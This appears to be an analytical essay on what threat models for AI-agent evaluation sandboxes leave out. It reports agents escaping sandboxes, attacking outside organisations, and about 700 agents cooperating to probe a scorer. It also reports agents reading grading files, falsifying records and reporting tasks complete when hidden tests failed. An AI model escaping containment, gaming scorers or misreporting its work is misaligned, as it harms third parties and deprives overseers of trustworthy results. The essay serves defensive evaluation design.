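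The effect on task scores was clearer. Codex CLI's average on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file's instructions included adding a safeguard against repeated requests, and Codex CLI added it where the task didn't require it, so the hidden tests failed. Dhuri considers this a defensible reading of the file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half the hidden tests passed. Those 11 steps came from only four projects, because each project's later steps inherited the error from the first.

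The average across all four agents fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, but this describes none of them well. The study can show that an ordinary rules file can badly hurt one agent's work, but it tested too few agents to show how often that would happen across agents or rules files. A laboratory should test its instructions on the agent it plans to use.

The study's agents ran in a container with restricted network access, but Dhuri's harness had unintentionally left four providers' API keys in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four. The audit found no agent that used another provider's key.

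### Blocking or recording

When a gate stops a forbidden request, it changes what happens next. One agent in Dhuri's study sent seven requests after it encountered the gate, which it might not have done if the first had succeeded. If the rest of an attack depends on a blocked step, the operators never see it.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records the attack instead. It runs the agent in a microVM and logs the system calls and network traffic of every process. The attack can run to completion inside the microVM, and each step that matches a rule raises an alert. The log also includes activity that a transcript can miss. If the agent runs a script, the transcript may contain a single command, while the system calls show which files the script opened.

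Bühler and colleagues tested five types of attack hidden in packages of instructions for the agent. They ran each type five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 malicious runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18 attacks. It raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses came from one type of attack, which changed a setting inside the workspace that would do harm only later. The recorder logged the change, but no rule classified it as forbidden, so a blocker with the same rules would have missed it too.

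A separate experiment covered tasks that agents had passed in all three attempts. In 6 of 88 combinations of task and model, recordings showed that the agent had read the grading files, which was not detectable from the scores alone. All six involved the same DeepSeek model, which had passed 27 tasks in all three attempts.

The monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown, but with ten runs per condition the test could detect only large effects. The monitoring tools run inside the agent's microVM. This is adequate for the paper's threat model, which assumes a benign agent with malicious instructions, but an agent that took over the microVM's kernel could presumably alter the monitoring record.

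Detecting a breach after it happens is enough only if the operators can still prevent or reverse the damage. They often can when a hidden rule leaks. If they read the record before anybody uses the result, they can close the leak, draw a new rule and repeat the affected block of runs. These steps come too late if the score has already been used to reward a model in training, or if the leaked answer belongs to a fixed benchmark and has become public.

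A sandbox needs to block access to secrets, because somebody may use a stolen key or read private data before the operators see the log. It also needs to block access to files outside the workspace, unless the agent writes only to a disposable copy. Actions that could harm people outside the experiment need to be blocked too.

In the rule experiment, the laboratory can block access to all three assets without making the task harder, and can also keep a record. To learn what the agent would do after a control failed, it can run a separate test in an isolated virtual machine with a dummy rule and dummy keys.

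## What may a threat model leave out?

The rule experiment's threat model excludes, without giving reasons, unknown flaws in the kernel or sandbox software, information leaked through the timing of the oracle's answers, dishonest operators, and physical access to the host.

Internet standards are published as numbered documents called RFCs, each of which must contain a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003; RFC 3552) noted that these sections had historically been weak. It told authors to describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)". Authors must also say which of the remaining attacks the protocol withstands, which it doesn't, and what risk is left for its users.

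Rescorla and Korver point out that nearly every security system is vulnerable to an attacker with enough determination and resources, so a threat model has to exclude some attacks. In their model, they assume that the attacker has almost complete control of the network but that the computers at both ends are uncompromised. They explain that defending against a compromised end is extraordinarily difficult, although a good design can limit the damage.

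That exclusion doesn't apply to agents, because the adversary runs code inside one of the endpoints. It is open to revision even for ordinary protocols. Arkko and Farrell have drafted possible changes to RFC 3552, one of which would add a discussion of security compromises.

If a threat model doesn't name its exclusions, readers can't tell whether the laboratory closed a route, judged it unlikely or never thought of it. For *Benchmark Contamination*, two outside coders checked 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers, for five ways in which test answers can reach a model. No document addressed all five. The coders often disagreed (their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the detailed rates are unreliable, but documents that address all five still seem to be rare.

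### What recent papers exclude

In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) promotes his own software for running agents, which compares what an agent did with what its log recorded. He lists what his threat model excludes with unusual care. The exclusions include *timing races*, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For these and other low-level attacks, he names the controls that should take over, such as process isolation and separation of duties. He also warns that his perfect detection rate doesn't cover these attacks. He leaves a second group of attacks to future work without giving a reason for excluding them.

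| Threat | Scope statement | Treated differently elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel exploits | *Contain, Conform, Compare* puts them out of scope | Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may control its machine's kernel |
| Hypervisor flaws | Prasakis: an attacker "would have to escape the virtual machine monitor" | Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the hypervisor may be malicious |
| Hardware side channels | Abdollahi and colleagues: their guarantee does not "eliminate all timing and covert channels" | Singh and colleagues suggest dedicated hardware for sensitive runs |
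| Timing races | Metere: "TOCTOU races on the corpus" | The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* defends against them |
| Dishonest operators | Metere: "operator collusion with full corpus access" | Singh and colleagues ask for separate roles, unalterable logs and independent review |
| Persuasion of staff | *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* excludes it | Singh and colleagues' separate roles, meant for insiders, would help |
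| Prior knowledge from training | *Benchmark Contamination*: for closed models, "the truthful entry is often unknown" | A fresh random rule makes a memorised answer useless |

Some of these are admissions rather than formal exclusions. Prasakis, for example, doesn't list hypervisor flaws as out of scope, and the reader has to infer that exclusion from what his design depends on.

The right-hand column shows that most of these exclusions are choices. A laboratory can exclude something for four different reasons, and each needs a different test.

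### When another control handles it

A laboratory that relies on another control should name it, say what protection it must provide, and show that it was active during the run. When a protocol relies on a lower layer of security, Rescorla and Korver require its authors to specify what that layer protects and how secure the combination is. Stating only that the protocol should run over that layer is not enough.

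The two controls also shouldn't share a point of failure. Singh and colleagues warn that controls can fail together if they rely on the same compromised clock, sensor or source of authority. For example, the log is a poor backup for the sandbox if one administrator account manages both.

Leaving out a route because another control closes it is especially risky when two organisations share the work, since each may assume that the other has closed it. Rescorla and Korver warned in 2003 that networks that look disconnected may not be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that test environments the company and its evaluation partner believed were offline had internet access, and that its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with the partner, and says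 that validating every access path beforehand could have helped. Developers should reconsider this kind of exclusion whenever the other control changes or a different supplier takes it over.

### When the threat seems unlikely

Earlier guidance from the internet's Network Working Group requires authors either to defend against an unlikely attack or to argue convincingly that it is unrealistic in some environment and restrict the protocol to that environment. This restriction is easy to forget, but a container that is adequate for a small model on its own machine may be inadequate for a frontier model on a shared cluster.

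How unlikely a threat must be before a threat model can leave it out depends on the asset. For the hidden rule, it depends on how often the excluded failure reveals the rule. Without leaks, a pass is 1,024 times as likely from an able agent as from a guesser. A leak in 1% of runs cuts that factor to about 91, but a leak in one run in 10,000 only cuts it to 929. Leaving the failure out therefore does little harm as long as leaks are much rarer than the guesser's lucky passes.

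For secrets, host files and people outside the experiment, a single breach can do the damage, so a laboratory that judges a breach unlikely in one run still has to consider how many runs it plans. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Those six weren't independent, since four affected the same organisation. But if breaches were independent and occurred at that rate, a laboratory would have a 4% chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs and a 99% chance in 100,000.

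A decision to exclude a threat can also become outdated, as the exclusion of container flaws shows. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models, when prompted to escape, could reliably exploit common container misconfigurations. The threat model therefore has to cover misconfigurations again, since operators cause them and can check for them. It should also cover flaws with a published fix, because operators can install the fix.

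The evidence is mixed on whether a threat model can leave out unknown flaws. Every successful breakout in AISI's tests used an already disclosed vulnerability, and no model solved the hardest scenarios, which supports leaving unknown flaws out. But Anthropic's report says that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment in July. For frontier models, a laboratory that excludes unknown container flaws should probably have a second boundary behind the container.

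AISI also found that each doubling of the compute budget raised success by about the same amount. Its runs stopped at 2.5 million tokens, and a run that lasts several days could use far more. A laboratory that excludes a threat because of such tests should record which model and budget they used, and reconsider the exclusion when it uses a more capable model or a larger budget.

### When the loss is acceptable

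A threat model may leave out some failures because they do little enough harm to accept. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude denial of service, so a malicious host can stop an agent in Airlock, and the user loses the run. Such a loss is acceptable if the people who would bear it know how large it could be and have agreed to it. Rescorla and Korver require a description of the remaining risk, which gives users the information they need to decide.

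A laboratory can leave a threat out of its threat model if it would lose only its own run, but it can't accept a loss on behalf of outsiders who don't know that the experiment exists. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The laboratory should reconsider the exclusion when someone new would share the loss, for example when another team's jobs move to the same host.

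### When nobody can measure it

Evaluators can't inspect what a closed model saw in training, so the disclosure form in *Benchmark Contamination* accepts "unknown" as an answer. But "we couldn't measure it" can gradually turn into "it's unlikely". Singh and colleagues rule out using intuition to upgrade or downgrade unknown evidence, and they count it as absent when they decide how strong a claim may be.

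An indirect test can sometimes help. *Benchmark Contamination* proposes that evaluators choose, before scoring, changes to the test that leave the tested ability the same, such as new names or numbers, and report the scores with and without them. In the rule experiment, the laboratory could present the lamps as switches in a shuffled order. A clear drop in the score would suggest that the agent had relied on familiarity with the original puzzle. No drop would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the model may have practised the variant too. The exclusion should be reconsidered if a better measurement becomes possible, for example if the developer lets somebody search the training data.

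### The rule experiment's exclusions, with reasons

The table gives a ground for three of the original exclusions and adds three that the threat model didn't mention.

| Exclusion | Ground | Reason | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in the kernel or sandbox software | Judged unlikely | Patched host, a virtual machine around the container, few runs | The laboratory uses a stronger model, a larger token budget or many more runs |
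| Dishonest operators | Another control | One person runs the oracle and another checks its log | One person does both |
| Physical access to the host | Another control | Locked machine room | The host moves |
| The agent wastes its own run | Loss accepted | Only the laboratory loses, and it can repeat the run | Other people's jobs share the host |
| Persuasion of staff | Judged unlikely | Nobody reads or answers the agent's messages during the run | Staff start approving its requests |
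| Practice on similar puzzles | Cannot be measured | Closed training data; the laboratory also reports a score on a variant | Somebody can search the training data |

The fourth original exclusion, the timing of the oracle's answers, isn't worth keeping. The oracle gives at most twelve answers, so it could send each one exactly a second after the query, as long as it always finishes within that second. This would add about twelve seconds to the run and take less effort than defending the exclusion.

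### When isolated agents share a service

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how agents in an OpenAI evaluation came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them communicated through shared infrastructure, and about 700 took part in the attack. As METR understands it, the service they shared wasn't designed to isolate its users.

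In effect, the evaluation relied on the service for a protection the service didn't offer. Testing each sandbox separately could easily have missed the problem, because every agent had permission to use the service. To catch it, a laboratory needs a test that spans two sandboxes. A script in one leaves a harmless marker in each service they share, and a script in the other looks for the markers.

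The incident also casts doubt on threat models that judge an attack by what one agent can do. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. One reason is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Excluding an attack as too hard for the model may therefore depend on an unstated assumption that the agents can't cooperate. Anyone who adds a shared service should reconsider every exclusion of that kind, including those that have nothing to do with the network.

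METR and OpenAI agreed that METR's investigation would not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the report can't show which control would have stopped the agents.

### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, although early accounts suggested that they wanted the answers. Willison (2026) wrote on 30 July that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face to try to get the benchmark's solutions. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, OpenAI said in its first disclosure that the breach had reached an answer key.

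According to METR, an answer key would have helped the agents little, because within hours they had found a way to generate valid answers themselves. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from records of other runs. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how answers were obtained.

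METR probably has the better evidence on motive, because it had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. But METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data lacked a small part of the activity. Agents had also falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, although METR saw only small-scale tests of this.

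The two accounts may also be compatible, since an agent can come across an answer key while trying to learn about a scorer. OpenAI's disclosure, as *Benchmark Contamination* reports it, is about what the agents reached, whereas METR's finding is about what they were looking for.

Moving the answer key out of reach does little to deter agents whose motive is to learn how the scorer works. The evaluators could instead tell them. In OpenAI's case, this might have removed the reason for the attack, but the agents could then have submitted their generated answers and received a false pass. The rule experiment doesn't have this problem, because its scorer only compares the submission with the rule, and knowing this doesn't help an agent that can't see the rule.

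### What an exclusion does to a score

Singh and colleagues propose that a claim is no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence, meaning evidence whose failure alone would invalidate the argument. This rule can be applied to a score obtained when a threat model leaves something out. A strong grade requires documented measurements that others can review. Moderate evidence is documented and plausible but not fully validated.

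Suppose the agent in the rule experiment names the right rule, and the laboratory claims that the agent worked it out from the oracle's answers.

| Necessary evidence | Grade |
|---|---|
| The oracle drew a fresh rule | Strong |
| The log of queries is complete | Strong |
| The sandbox blocks the known routes to the rule | Strong |
| The agent didn't use an unknown flaw in the kernel or sandbox software | Unclear, so it counts as absent |

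Under the rule, the claim has no support, however good the first three rows are. (Singh and colleagues grade containment as a single dimension. Splitting it in two makes the effect of the exclusion visible.)

The laboratory has two honest ways to repair the claim. It can collect evidence about the excluded threat, such as host monitoring that shows no unexpected access to the oracle. This might justify a moderate grade, which would make the claim moderate too. Or it can add the exclusion to the claim and say that the agent worked out the rule from the answers, provided that no unknown flaw gave the agent the rule. This narrower claim can be strong. But the laboratory can't keep the original wording and delete the last row, because a dimension "cannot be removed merely because its grade is inconvenient".

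One of Singh and colleagues' examples works the same way. An agent completes many tasks with simulated websites and tools, and somebody concludes that it can safely use real accounts. That conclusion has no evidence behind it, because nobody has tested whether permissions would contain the agent on real accounts. The narrower claim, that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools, can still be true.

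The rule limits the grade a claim can get but doesn't give the probability that the claim is true, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A claim that needs five moderate supports gets the same grade as a claim that needs one, although more can go wrong with five.

Grading the evidence also doesn't account for the size of the score, and a rare leak matters far more to a low score than to a high one. A laboratory should therefore both grade the evidence and estimate how far the excluded failure could move the score.

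### Do exclusions excuse weak design?

A designer who knows what a sandbox can't stop can leave those weaknesses out of the threat model, and the sandbox will then pass every test in scope. Metere calls his software "fully safe" from the classes of attack it was built to detect. He states the limits, but someone who remembers only the perfect score will overestimate the protection.

Difficulty can also be an excuse for leaving out an attack. Airlock is designed to enforce its policy even if the agent controls its own kernel and the host is hostile. Abdollahi and colleagues report that file-system performance fell by less than 15% and network bandwidth by half or more, though they say the bandwidth loss has a limited effect on typical tasks. These measurements are approximate, but they weaken the argument that defending against kernel exploits adds too much overhead.

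The reply to this objection is that experiments are impossible if the adversary is unlimited. An agent that could defeat any hardware could read the rule from the oracle's memory and then alter the log, so no result would mean anything. Even Abdollahi and colleagues trust the processor and its firmware. A laboratory that refused to exclude anything from its threat model would have to stop experimenting or, more likely, would exclude things without recording them.

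This reply shows that a threat model needs exclusions, but it doesn't justify any particular one. RFC 3552 makes omissions harder to excuse by listing attacks that every author must consider, including eavesdropping and message modification. The seven threats in the first table could start a similar list for agent sandboxes. It would also help if the laboratory wrote down its exclusions before building the sandbox, and if someone other than the designer approved the reasons for them.

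The laboratory should also compare the routes it excludes with the ones it defends, because an agent trying to escape will probably use the easiest route it can find. If a kernel exploit is much harder than anything in the tests, excluding it adds little risk for now. But if the threat model excludes misconfigurations and nobody has checked the host for them, strengthening the other controls may achieve very little.
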